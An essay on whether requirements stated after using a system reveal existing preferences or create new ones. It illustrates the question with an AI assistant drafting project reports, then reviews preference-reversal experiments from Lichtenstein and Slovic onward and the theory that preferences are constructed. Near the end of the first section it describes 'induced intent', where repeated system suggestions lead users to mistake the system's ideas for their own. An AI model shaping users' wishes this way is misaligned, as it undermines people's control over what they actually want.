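# Do requirements stated after deployment reveal existing preferences or create new ones?

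## What "I'll know it when I see it" leaves open

A post-deployment requirement is a demand that users first make of a system after they have used it. Software developers have dealt with such demands for decades, and people who hand work to AI agents now make them too. The requirement may express a latent preference, which the person had before using the system but had not put into words. Or it may express a constructed preference, which forms while the person answers a question, makes a choice or uses something, and which could have been different if the question or system had been different. Psychologists and economists have argued about the general question since the 1970s. The answer affects what a system should do with the requirement.

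Suppose a manager has an AI assistant write a weekly project report and gives no instructions about layout. The assistant starts each report with the work completed, then covers the budget, and ends with the risks. The first report covers a quiet week. The second mentions in its last paragraph that a supplier is running late. After reading both, the manager writes back, "put the risks first".

She is the principal here, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Systems Treat Intent* that when people act on their own intentions, the same person has the intention and carries it out. An assistant carries out someone else's intention, so it has to work from whatever the principal has managed to express.

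If the assistant had asked the manager at the start how she wanted the report laid out, she might well have replied that she would know a good one when she saw it. The phrase goes back to Justice Potter Stewart's short opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). Ohio had fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for showing the French film *Les Amants*, and the Court reversed the conviction. Stewart thought that the Constitution allowed states to punish only hard-core pornography. He doubted that he could ever define that category intelligibly, "but I know it when I see it", he wrote, and he concluded that the film did not belong to it. Software engineers, including Barry Boehm, later borrowed the phrase for users who cannot specify a system in advance. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, describes a user who cannot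 explain what she needs from a new chemical-tracking system but says she will know it when she sees it. Business analysts dread hearing this, because the developers must then guess what she needs and find out only after building it that they guessed wrong.

When Justice Potter Stewart wrote "I know it when I see it", he had already seen the film and judged it. A user who says "I'll know it when I see it" is predicting her own reaction, and the prediction can come true in two ways. She may already have a standard that she can apply but cannot state, which is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi meant by "we can know more than we can tell". Or she may have no standard until she sees the drafts, and form one by reacting to them. In both cases she feels sure about a draft and says so, which doesn't show whether she had the standard beforehand.

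### Four explanations of one request

At least four things could have happened to the manager. She may always have wanted the risks first, perhaps after years of reading reports in that order, and not realized that the assistant wouldn't know. Or the reports may have created the preference. After reading two that ended on the risks, she started turning to the last paragraph and came to judge a report by it. This would be criteria drift, in which judging outputs changes people's standards. She may also have learned a fact, such as that the director she forwards the report to reads only the first half page. Or her circumstances may have changed because head office brought the delivery date forward in the second week, leaving her with no slack and needing different things from a report.

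The learned fact is hard to classify because it can look like either a latent preference or a constructed one. Suppose the manager wanted all along for the director to hear about problems early, but her belief about the director's reading habits changed, and her preference between two layouts changed with it. Judged by her original wish, the requirement is latent, and she will probably say, with some truth, that this is what she wanted from the start. But someone comparing the layouts would call it constructed, since she had no complaint about the old order two weeks ago.

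A manager who wants risks listed first only because the director doesn't read every page can drop the requirement when a new director arrives who does, but one who simply likes to see risks first will keep it. An assistant that has stored only the instruction cannot tell which reason applies.

### A counterfactual test

Stating the difference exactly takes a little vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone: this person prefers X to Y. Write X ≽ Y for "she finds X at least as good as Y". A preference ordering ranks a set of options by that relation, and theorists usually ask two things of it:

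- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

On the day she delegated the report, the manager may have had no view on whether a risks-first layout was better than a progress-first one, which is different from finding them equally good. In that case, her ordering of the layouts had a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some gaps can close in only one way, because the person already has a complete ordering and can discover it through reflection or further knowledge. Other gaps can close in several ways, and it is "genuinely undetermined" which. Some never close, as when a person cannot say whether the death of one friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances. A latent preference resembles a gap that can close in only one way, and a constructed preference resembles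 one that can close in several.

One test is whether the same person would have stated the same requirement after using a different system, or after seeing the same outputs in another order. Suppose another assistant had put the budget at the end instead of the risks, or the manager had read the report about the late supplier before the one about the quiet week. If she would have asked for risks first in every case, she already had that preference and the reports only prompted her to state it. If she would have asked for the budget first in some cases, the reports helped create her preference.

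Changing the system changes what she sees and may teach her different facts. Changing the order leaves her with nearly the same facts by the end, so a requirement that depends on order is harder to attribute to learning. Neither change can detect a preference created by new circumstances. With the delivery date brought forward, she would have asked for risks first whoever wrote the reports, and the requirement would look latent even though she did not have the preference on day one. Detecting this also requires knowing what she would have picked on day one.

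| What happened | After a different system | Same reports, other order | Shown both layouts on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent preference | Same requirement | Same requirement | Picks risks first |
| Constructed preference | May differ | May differ | No settled choice |
| Learned fact | Differs if the system does not bring out the fact | Same requirement | Picks risks first only if she already knows the fact |
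| Changed circumstances | Same requirement | Same requirement | Has no reason yet to pick risks first |

The day-one comparison in the last column could create the preference it was supposed to detect. Showing someone two layouts and asking her to pick is a form of elicitation, which means any procedure for getting people to express preferences, such as choosing, pricing, rating or reacting to a draft. According to Slovic's *The construction of preference*, a main theme of two decades of research on decisions is that elicitation often constructs preferences and does not merely reveal them. The manager's two weeks of reading were also an elicitation, though nobody planned them as one.

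### What the test does not settle

Taken literally, the test gives the wrong result when someone makes no request. A manager with a latent preference for seeing the risks first would not have asked for that layout if another assistant had used it from the start. The test should therefore require that she would make the same choice between layouts with either assistant, whether or not she would have asked for one.

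A verdict of "latent" also makes sense only relative to a stated range of encounters, such as competent reports on this project. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, separate two meanings of "constructed". If it means that a preference changes across contexts, they argue, preferences are always constructed, because context influences nearly every part of judgement and choice. A strange enough run of reports would have led any manager to ask for something else.

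"Constructed" can also mean that a person calculates the preference while judging or choosing, but the test can classify such a preference as latent. Suppose a manager works out on the spot that risks-first suits her, and would have worked it out from any competent report. Her preference passes the test as latent, though on day one she had only its ingredients. The test measures dependence on the encounter, which is arguably the right thing to measure for an assistant, since the encounter is the part that its own output can alter.

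Whether a preference already existed can also depend on how specifically it is described. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that his field had overstated how much preferences are constructed, and that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions present "even before being tested". Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift largely agree in *The Synthesis of Preference*, but they suspect that what exists beforehand is often more general than a preference for a product. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition toward sweet foods, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. Nobody could have wanted the motion-sensitive remote of Nintendo's Wii console before encountering one, yet many people may have had a strong disposition toward lifelike games. Similarly, the manager may have disliked surprises for twenty years. "Put the risks first" is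 one form that dislike could take, and with a different assistant she might have asked for a separate alert instead. Her preference would then be latent if described as a dislike of surprises, but constructed if described as wanting the risks first.

Nor does the answer have to be all or nothing. Kivetz and colleagues cite a model by Amos Tversky and Simonson in which the value of an option x, met within a set of options S, is

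V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S).

Here v(x) is what the option is worth to the person regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is what the surrounding options add or take away, and θ is the weight on g. Call the two layouts R (risks first) and P (progress first). The manager prefers R when v(R) − v(P) is greater than θ · [g(P, S) − g(R, S)]. If she cares a great deal about the layout, the left side is large and no ordinary set of reports will reverse her choice. If she barely cares, a small effect from the context is enough to reverse it. The same reports could therefore reveal an existing preference in one manager and determine the choice of another, even if θ is the same for both.

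Nobody can observe what the same person would have asked for after using a different system. An experimenter can randomly assign people to one of two systems. If more people ask for risks first after using one system than after using the other, the systems affected some people's requests, but the figures do not identify whose. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether inherent preferences drove any particular choice. Their example is Simonson's own sudden attraction to a pillow, which may have come from a dormant preference or from something in the shop that he had not noticed.

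Knowing for certain whether a requirement revealed an existing preference or created a new one would not settle whether the assistant should comply. People acquire many of their tastes from what they happen to encounter, and they do not usually consider those tastes any less their own.

### Three kinds of gap

Designers of AI systems have to act without knowing any of this, so they build in an assumption. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and sorted the systems by how they treat a detail the user has left open. The manager, for example, asked for a weekly report without specifying the order of its parts. A system can treat the order as underconstrained, meaning that any reasonable order would satisfy her, so it picks a default and lets her edit the result. It can treat the order as underexpressed, meaning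 that she has one in mind but hasn't conveyed it. The system would then naturally propose a reading for her to confirm or correct, and treat a correction as a sign that it guessed wrong, not as a new preference. Or it can treat the order as indeterminate, meaning that she cares about the order but has no answer yet, and would form her condition as she accepted some alternatives and rejected others. Systems usually handle this case by generating several candidates.

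Underexpressed intent corresponds to a latent preference, and indeterminate intent to a constructed one. If the intent was indeterminate on day one, then "put the risks first" is a new preference, and it must have come from a learned fact, changed circumstances or construction.

These labels describe what each design presupposes about users' intent, because a paper about a system does not reveal what its users were thinking. Ram and colleagues illustrate the underexpressed gap with Gensors, a tool with which people build their own camera-based sensors. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and be unable to state the criteria. But the parent may instead decide what counts as mischief only when the footage comes in, and the coding would be the same. The same caution applies to their remark about systems that offer users options to pick from: "A different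 candidate set would have produced a different intent." The remark states a result for the counterfactual test, but it describes a type of design, and the review did not show anyone a second set of candidates.

Whichever gap they assume, most of the systems produce something first and ask the user to react. Ram and colleagues connect this to how easy it has become to generate candidates, and they object that designers fall back on recognition even when the user's intent is already well formed. "I'll know it when I see it" was once an obstacle for developers and is now the ordinary way of working. This makes it harder to sort latent preferences from constructed ones afterwards. Over repeated rounds of suggestion and acceptance, users can come to believe that the system's idea was their own, which the review calls an induced intent. If the assistant had once moved the risks to the top unprompted,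 and the manager had liked it, she might later sincerely say that she had always wanted them there.

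## Preference reversals between choosing and pricing, 1971 to 1990

Standard economic theory assumes that a person already has a ranking of the options before she is asked, and that her choices, or the prices she names, reveal it. This requires equivalent ways of asking to yield the same ranking, a condition called procedure invariance. Economists took this condition for granted, according to *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003), which reviews the experiments that cast doubt on it. A simple test is to ask one person both to choose between two options and to price each one. A preference reversal occurs when she chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other.

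The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic were the first to report such reversals, after deliberately looking for them. Their 1968 study had found that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the odds, while the prices people put on gambles depended mostly on the money at stake. This suggested that people could be offered two gambles and choose one but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs made up of a "P bet", which offered a high probability of winning a modest amount, and a "$ bet", which offered a lower probability of winning much more.

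### One pair worked through

In one of their pairs, the P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $ bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost exactly the same:

- P bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- $ bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Lichtenstein and Slovic later used a version of this pair with points instead of dollars, and their transcript of an interview records one student's answers. His P bet offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance of losing 100. His $ bet offered 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 of losing 150. He chose between the bets three times and took the P bet every time. He also priced each bet three times, always naming 400 points for the P bet but 500, then 650, then 550 for the $ bet.

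Write ≻ for "better than" and ~ for "exactly as good as", and suppose that his final prices state what the bets were worth to him. Then:

1. $ ~ 550 points, and P ~ 400 points.
2. 550 points ≻ 400 points, because more is better.
3. By transitivity, $ ≻ P.
4. He chose the P bet, so P ≻ $.

No single preference ordering contains both line 3 and line 4. To avoid the contradiction, someone could deny that the student wanted more points, which is hopeless, that his preferences were transitive, or that his prices and choices reflected the same preferences, which means giving up procedure invariance. He might also have made mistakes, though he would have had to err in the same direction three times. He priced the P bet at 400 points, the most it can ever pay, and still priced the $ bet higher.

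This kind of inconsistency can cost money. Suppose an experimenter sells the student the $ bet for the 550 points he says it is worth, swaps it for the P bet, which he prefers, and buys the P bet back for 400. The student again owns neither bet but has lost 150 points. The experimenter can repeat this as long as the student stands by his answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic described this "money pump" to participants who were reluctant to revise their answers. Of the 11 they interviewed, six changed something after a little persuasion and three only once they understood the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

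### Selling prices, buying prices and real stakes

The student's bets come from the third of the 1971 experiments. In the first, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The bets and payments were imaginary. In the second, which used 49 new pairs, participants named the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 undergraduates played for real money and won between 80 cents and $8. Each made every choice and named every price three times. Before the third answer, which was binding, the experimenter reminded him of the first two.

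In the third experiment, students also did best by stating their true selling prices. After a student named his price for a bet, a roulette spin set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could not raise the offer, but it could make him miss an offer above the bet's worth. Most later experiments used some form of this procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had devised in 1964.

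The proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report give these reversal rates:

| Experiment | Students analysed | Price requested | Stakes | P bet chosen, $ bet priced higher (share of P choices) | $ bet chosen, P bet priced higher (share of $ choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

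The direction of the contradictions matters more than their number. Careless people should contradict themselves in both directions, but in every experiment most contradictions ran in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. Roughly nine in ten did so with selling prices, and about two thirds with buying prices. The students also did not seem indifferent. On a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong one, choices in the first experiment averaged 2.94, and students who reversed felt as strongly about their choices as those who did not.

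Selling prices produced more of these reversals than buying prices, mainly because people asked so much for the $ bets. Their selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the $ bets and a few cents below it for the P bets. When buying, they offered slightly less than expected value for the $ bets and 44 cents less for the P bets. Under utility theory, we would expect more reversals with buying prices, because a buyer is poorer by the price of the bet whatever the outcome, so her buying prices need not rank the bets as her choices do. Her selling prices should rank them the same way as her choices.

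Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards for everything else, usually by too little. A P bet needs hardly any adjustment, while a $ bet needs a lot. Choosing offers no such starting point, since people can compare the two bets attribute by attribute. Evidence from the 49 pairs in the second experiment supports this. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The size of the losses had no differential effect on their prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with how many students priced the $ bet higher, but did not correlate with how many chose it.

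### Attempts to make the effect disappear

Results from college students answering questions in a laboratory are easy to criticise, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money. They first reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) and published them in 1973. The gamblers used different strategies for choosing and for pricing, as the students had, and their preferences reversed on bets with negative expected value as well as on favourable ones.

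Economists were harder to convince. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics" and reported them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They suspected that earlier participants had too little reason to think carefully. Even in the 1971 experiment with real stakes, the students learned how points converted into money only after the experiment ended. Playing every bet also made participants richer or poorer along the way, which might have changed their attitude to risk. So Grether and Plott reused the 1971 pairs of bets with two groups. One group received a flat $7. The other played for real money, but the experimenters paid for only one decision, drawn at random at the end, so that winnings could not accumulate.

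Prices contradicted 56% of the choices of P bets in the flat-fee group and 70% in the group playing for money. Grether and Plott concluded that incentives had made the phenomenon stronger. Braga shows that this conclusion depends on the denominator. People playing for real money chose the P bet less often, in 36% of cases against 49%. As a share of all choices, predicted reversals fell slightly with real money, from 29.0% to 26.4%, while opposite reversals rose from 5.7% to 8.4%. Incentives left the effect roughly unchanged, and it still counted against the theory. In a second experiment, Grether and Plott tested whether the word "sell" prompted people to haggle. They asked instead for the exact sum that would leave a person indifferent between the money and the bet, and the reversal rates barely changed.

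In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the nominal stakes by a hundred and had 84 participants compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs. Participants reversed on 45% of P choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's data. The same year, Reilly put participants' cash on the desk in front of them and told some of them the expected values of the bets, which made reversals less frequent, though they remained common.

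One later change to the experiment did eliminate most reversals. Harrison, writing in 1994, argued that a reversal cost the participants in Reilly's experiment well under a cent per decision on average, so they had no reason to take care. When he made the P bet worth a dollar more than the $ bet in expected value, reversals of both kinds fell to 10% of all choices, from 45% with the original pairs. Braga finds this unconvincing because a dollar was between 26% and 79% of what the $ bets were worth, and almost anyone will choose a bet that much better and also price it higher. Harrison's result is therefore a weak defence of the theory, but it does show that reversals are much less common when one bet is clearly better. The 1971 pairs were near ties by design, with each bet clearly ahead on one attribute, so the rates in these experiments don't indicate how often people contradict themselves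 when one option is plainly better.

### Intransitive preferences or a failure of procedure invariance?

The student's contradiction had two possible explanations, and the early experiments could not distinguish between them. His preferences may have been circular, which some decision theories allow, and his choice and his prices may both have reflected them accurately. Or pricing and choosing may have produced different rankings.

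Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated the two by adding a third option, a fixed sum of cash X that lay between a person's two prices. Take someone who chose P but priced $ higher, and let her choose between X and each of the bets. According to her prices, she should take the $ bet over X, and X over the P bet. Four things can happen:

| $ bet or X? | P bet or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
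| $ bet | X | Her choices are intransitive: P over $, $ over X, X over P |
| X | X | She priced the $ bet too high |
| $ bet | P bet | She priced the P bet too low |
| X | P bet | Both prices were off |

For the student above, X could have been 475 points. He would surely have taken 475 over a bet that pays 400 at most, so the explanation for his reversal would have depended only on whether he also took 475 over the $ bet.

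According to Loomes and Pogrebna's summary of the experiment in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), intransitivity accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect. The other 90% or more came from failures of procedure invariance, mainly $ bets priced too high and, to a lesser extent, P bets priced too low. Their first reservation is that participants played whichever bet they had priced higher, so only the order of the prices mattered and participants had no reason to get the amounts right. Their second is that someone's preferences might be circular only within a narrow band of cash amounts, which a preset X could miss. The 5% to 10% may therefore be too low.

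"Too high" and "too low" here mean relative to what the person chose. This diagnosis uses choices as the standard and treats the prices as mistaken, but the data don't require that.

### Contingent weighting

Why should a different question produce a different ranking? Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed that people weigh the attributes of an option differently depending on the task, an idea called contingent weighting. In a simplified form, let m(x) be how attractive a person finds the money in bet x, let q(x) be how attractive she finds its odds, and let w be the weight that task t puts on money:

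value of x under task t = w(t) · m(x) + (1 − w(t)) · q(x).

Suppose the $ bet leads on money by M and the P bet leads on odds by Q. If w(t) is the weight a person gives to money in task t, she ranks the $ bet first when w(t) · M is greater than (1 − w(t)) · Q, or equivalently when w(t) exceeds Q / (M + Q). She reverses if the weight is below that threshold when she chooses and above it when she sets a price, even if her feelings about money and odds are the same in both tasks.

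The theory also applies to choices that aren't gambles. Braga describes a problem that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic gave to people in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One safety programme would cut casualties to 500 for $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took the more expensive programme. Other groups saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% preferred the more expensive programme. That programme would save 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each, an amount that two thirds of the people who chose apparently thought a life was worth, compared with almost none of those who filled in a cost.

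Random assignment could hardly produce a gap of that size, although the figures do not show any one person reversing, because different people did the two tasks. Two things could have shifted the weights. Asking for an answer in dollars may draw attention to dollars, an effect Lichtenstein and Slovic had suspected in pricing. Choosing may also favour whichever attribute people consider more important, since "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give. The road-safety problem cannot separate these explanations, because both would shift the answers in the same direction. A problem about job applicants helps a little. Whether the instructions called competence or creativity more important, people favoured the applicant who was better on that attribute more strongly when they chose than when they filled in a missing score.

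Contingent weighting makes it harder to treat choices as the standard for measuring preferences. If choosing inflates the weight people give to the more important attribute, choices are biased too, and there may be no neutral way to ask people what they prefer.

### Could noise produce the same pattern?

The best reply in defense of existing preferences is that the data are sound, but people may have a stable ordering that they report unreliably. They would then contradict themselves now and then, and an experimenter counting contradictions would find plenty even though no preference had changed.

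Lichtenstein and Slovic had thought of this. They let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, r the probability that she misreports her preference when choosing, and s the probability that she misreports it when pricing. A predicted reversal then happens with probability p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s), and an opposite one with probability pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

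(2p − 1)(s − r).

So random error alone can produce lopsided reversals, provided that most people really prefer the P bet and make more errors when pricing than when choosing. But random errors pull a majority towards an even split, and cannot reverse it unless people are wrong more often than right. Yet in all three experiments most choices favoured the P bet (51% in the first) while most prices favoured the $ bet (88% in the first).

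A defender could argue that the choices were coin flips, which fits the first experiment surprisingly well but the other evidence badly. Coin flips would make 44% of all responses predicted reversals and 6% opposite ones, compared with the 42.5% and 3.1% observed. But people who flip coins would not report strong preferences or switch bets when the losses change. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the noise model with a statistical test, although Braga points out that they tested only one setting of the model's parameters.

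A subtler kind of noise is harder to dismiss. Someone unsure what a bet is worth to her will not price it above its top prize. That leaves her almost no room to overprice a bet paying $4 with near certainty, and a great deal of room to overprice one that might pay $16. Honest uncertainty could therefore push up the prices of $ bets in particular. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested this in 1986, and Blavatskyy later built a formal model in which a person with a fixed utility function u picks A over B with probability

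[u(A) − u(L)]^α / ( [u(A) − u(L)]^α + [u(B) − u(L)]^α ).

L is the best gamble that is no better than either A or B, and α measures how reliably the person chooses by utility. At α = 0 she picks at random, and when α is large she almost always picks the option with the higher utility. Her price for a bet is then one draw from a range of prices, so it may differ the next time.

Collins and James (2015) tested this model in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*. Sixty people each made 90 decisions about P bets with a $12 prize and $ bets with a $40 prize, and Collins and James fitted the model to each person's answers. With noise alone, about 21% of responses should have been reversals in the predicted direction and about 20% in the opposite direction. With ordinary selling prices, the actual figures were 45% and 3%.

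They then changed the units of the answer. Instead of naming a dollar price for a bet they owned, participants held a sum of cash and named the chance of winning $12 or $40 that they would accept in exchange. Later they chose between gambles built from their own answers. Reversals in the predicted direction dropped to 17%, and opposite ones came to 10%. The noise model did much better here, with forecasts of 23% and 10%. So some reversals seem to be noise, and the large surplus that noise cannot explain appears when people have to answer in dollars.

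Participants more often valued a plainly worse gamble above a better one when they answered in probabilities, so those answers may not be closer to what people really want. Collins and James suggest that probability answers may agree with choices because the two tasks lead people into similar mistakes. In their estimates of individual attitudes to risk, a person who looked cautious under one method was no more likely than anyone else to look cautious under another, and all three correlations were slightly below zero. People who were erratic under one method did tend to be erratic under another, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64. The study had 60 participants and its model does not fit the selling prices, so it could have missed a weak link in risk attitudes. Still, if a settled attitude to risk lay behind all the answers, the estimates ought to have agreed more.

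Loomes and Pogrebna took a different approach to noise and asked the same questions many times. In their second experiment, 184 participants chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 (the $ bet) and an 80% chance of £12 (the P bet). They also chose four times between each bet and each of eight sums of cash, and the sum at which a person switched from the bet to the cash indicated how much the bet was worth to them. Using those inferred values, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. Participants also stated a value for each bet directly, on a slider that started at zero and with no mention of buying or selling. Using the stated values, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Eighty-five of them valued the $ bet above £12, the most the P bet could pay, yet chose the P bet all eight times.

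Inconsistent reporting of a single preference ordering could not easily produce that result, because each method was consistent with itself. People who stated a high value for one $ bet tended to state a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation between the stated value of a $ bet and the value inferred from choices about the same bet was only 0.17, but it was not zero, so the two methods may still draw on something in common.

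### Was there a preference before the question?

Noise alone cannot explain the reversals, but a bias in pricing could. A person might have a settled preference for the P bet, express it whenever she chooses, and be bad at converting it into money. Reversals rule out the claim that choices and prices both reflect one existing ordering, but one of them still might. The evidence for choices is that they were mostly transitive in Loomes and Pogrebna's data. However, stated values were at least as orderly in their own way, and Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method shows the "true" preference.

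Here, a consistent answer is not good evidence that a preference was there all along, though people often treat it that way. The student who chose the P bet all three times seemed sure of what he wanted, but he seemed equally sure that the $ bet was worth more. Someone who saw only his choices would have concluded that he had a clear latent preference for the P bet, while someone who saw only his prices would have concluded the same about the $ bet.

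His ranking of the two bets counts as constructed under the counterfactual test, because an equivalent question produced the opposite ranking. But his desire for more points, and presumably for better odds, was not constructed, because he had it however anyone asked. Harrison's lopsided pairs suggest that such desires also settle the ranking when one option is far enough ahead. The question seems to determine how much money he would trade for better odds, which decides the ranking only when the options are close.

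Participants also had no experience with these gambles, and reversals became rarer when Cox and Grether replaced individual pricing with markets in 1996. No one observed the participants before the first question, so their first choice may have expressed a ranking they already had, which the pricing task then distorted, or they may have formed both the choice and the price on the spot. Slovic later argued that people construct such preferences as they answer. The reversals are consistent with his view but can't establish it.

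## The theory that preferences are constructed, 1991 to 2003

Preference reversals showed that people can rank the same options differently when asked a different question, but this explains little without a way to predict which questions will change which answers. In the 1990s, psychologists tried to specify when people have to construct a preference and what they construct it from.

They already had some successful predictions. If people overprice risky bets because the prizes and the prices are both in dollars, reversals should become rarer when the prize is a week of free cinema or a dinner for two. In an experiment that Slovic reviews, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The same idea implies that people will reverse their preferences even when nothing is uncertain. Participants in another experiment considered pairs of payments such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years.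 They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher price on the later one.

Slovic opened his 1995 paper with a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to distinguish three views of people's values. Three baseball umpires explain how they call pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the first view, values exist beforehand, like body temperature, and people report them with some error. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people have no value to report until somebody asks. Slovic thought the evidence best fitted the third view.

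In a 1991 paper, "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?", Baruch Fischhoff treated the extent to which people already have preferences as a matter of degree. At one end of the range, people have a well-formed value for almost any question, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end, they have a few basic values and must work out on the spot what these imply. In between, they have thought through some parts of an issue and not others. A commuter comparing two routes she drives every week is near the first end, while someone asked what she would pay to protect a wetland she has never heard of is near the other. Researchers who place every question at the same end will read too much into the wetland answer or too little into the commuter's.

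### When people have to construct

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as with jobs, homes, surgery or the environment. Someone facing an unfamiliar option has no earlier answer to rely on. In one experiment he describes, people compared cleaner air with a better computer. Of these people, 41% chose the cleaner air, for which they had nobler reasons, but put a higher price on the computer, which resembles things that have prices.

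People are also more likely to construct a preference when attributes conflict. If one home is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another, any sensible way of deciding will favour it. If it is cheaper but farther away, the renter has to decide how much extra commuting she would accept for a lower rent, and she may never have thought about that. The third condition is a scale she cannot judge, such as a technical rating when she doesn't know which values are good.

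The theory allows for settled preferences when none of these conditions holds. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position that most researchers accept, in which consumers construct their preferences at first. Simonson later challenged his colleagues on how often the conditions hold outside the laboratory.

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people construct a preference once they have to. They argued that people know several strategies for deciding and pick one to suit the task, saving effort where they can without losing too much accuracy. Suppose a woman rates three flats out of 10, and cares about rent, location and light with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

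| Flat | Rent | Location | Light | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6.3 |

If she multiplies every rating by its weight and adds up the results, she takes flat B. If she compares only the rent, which matters most to her, she takes A. If she counts which flat wins on the most attributes, she takes C. Her ratings and weights are the same each time. The first strategy needs nine multiplications, while the second only requires comparing the rents. According to Payne, Bettman and Johnson, more options or less time should push her towards the shortcuts. She might therefore rent a different flat after viewing three on a quiet Sunday than after scrolling through thirty in her lunch break.

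A defender of existing preferences can reply that the person in the example really prefers B and that her shortcuts are just inaccurate ways of finding it. That reply works here because the example gives her exact weights, which real people may not have. Slovic also lists strategies that change the problem itself, such as dismissing a difference as unimportant or adding a new attribute to support the option already in the lead. He quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suspected that people often have several goals with no common measure, so that "there exists nothing to be maximized".

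### Attributes that count only in comparison

The clearest evidence about hard-to-judge scales comes from an experiment on second-hand books. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors who wanted a music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said what they would pay for each, while others saw only one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

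| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

Everybody answered the same question in the same units, so the explanations for reversals between choosing and pricing don't apply. Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Students could tell that a torn cover was bad, but most had no idea whether ten thousand entries was a lot, so those who saw only one dictionary priced it mainly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries, and they took that into account.

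In symbols, let J be the option that is better on the hard attribute x, and S the one that is better on the easy attribute y. If f and g are how good the values of x and y seem to a person, then J comes out ahead when

f(x of J) − f(x of S) > g(y of S) − g(y of J).

When people see one option at a time, f is almost flat, so the left side is close to zero and S wins. Putting the options side by side makes the left side larger but changes the right side much less, because people could already judge y without a comparison.

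In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) measured how little people's ratings can change with a score they don't know how to judge. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant who had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew nothing about the scale, the average rating rose only from 5.13 out of 10 for the lowest score to 5.84 for the highest. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, it rose from 3.04 to 8.30.

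One part of the famous dictionary result is weak. The $4 gap between students who saw only A and students who saw only B could easily be chance (p = 0.1), though the reversal as a whole could not. In a second experiment, students set salaries for two programmers. Those who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience, a clear difference. The weaker result came from students who saw both, who offered the more experienced candidate only $2,000 more (p = 0.1). The two experiments together support both halves of the claim better than either does alone.

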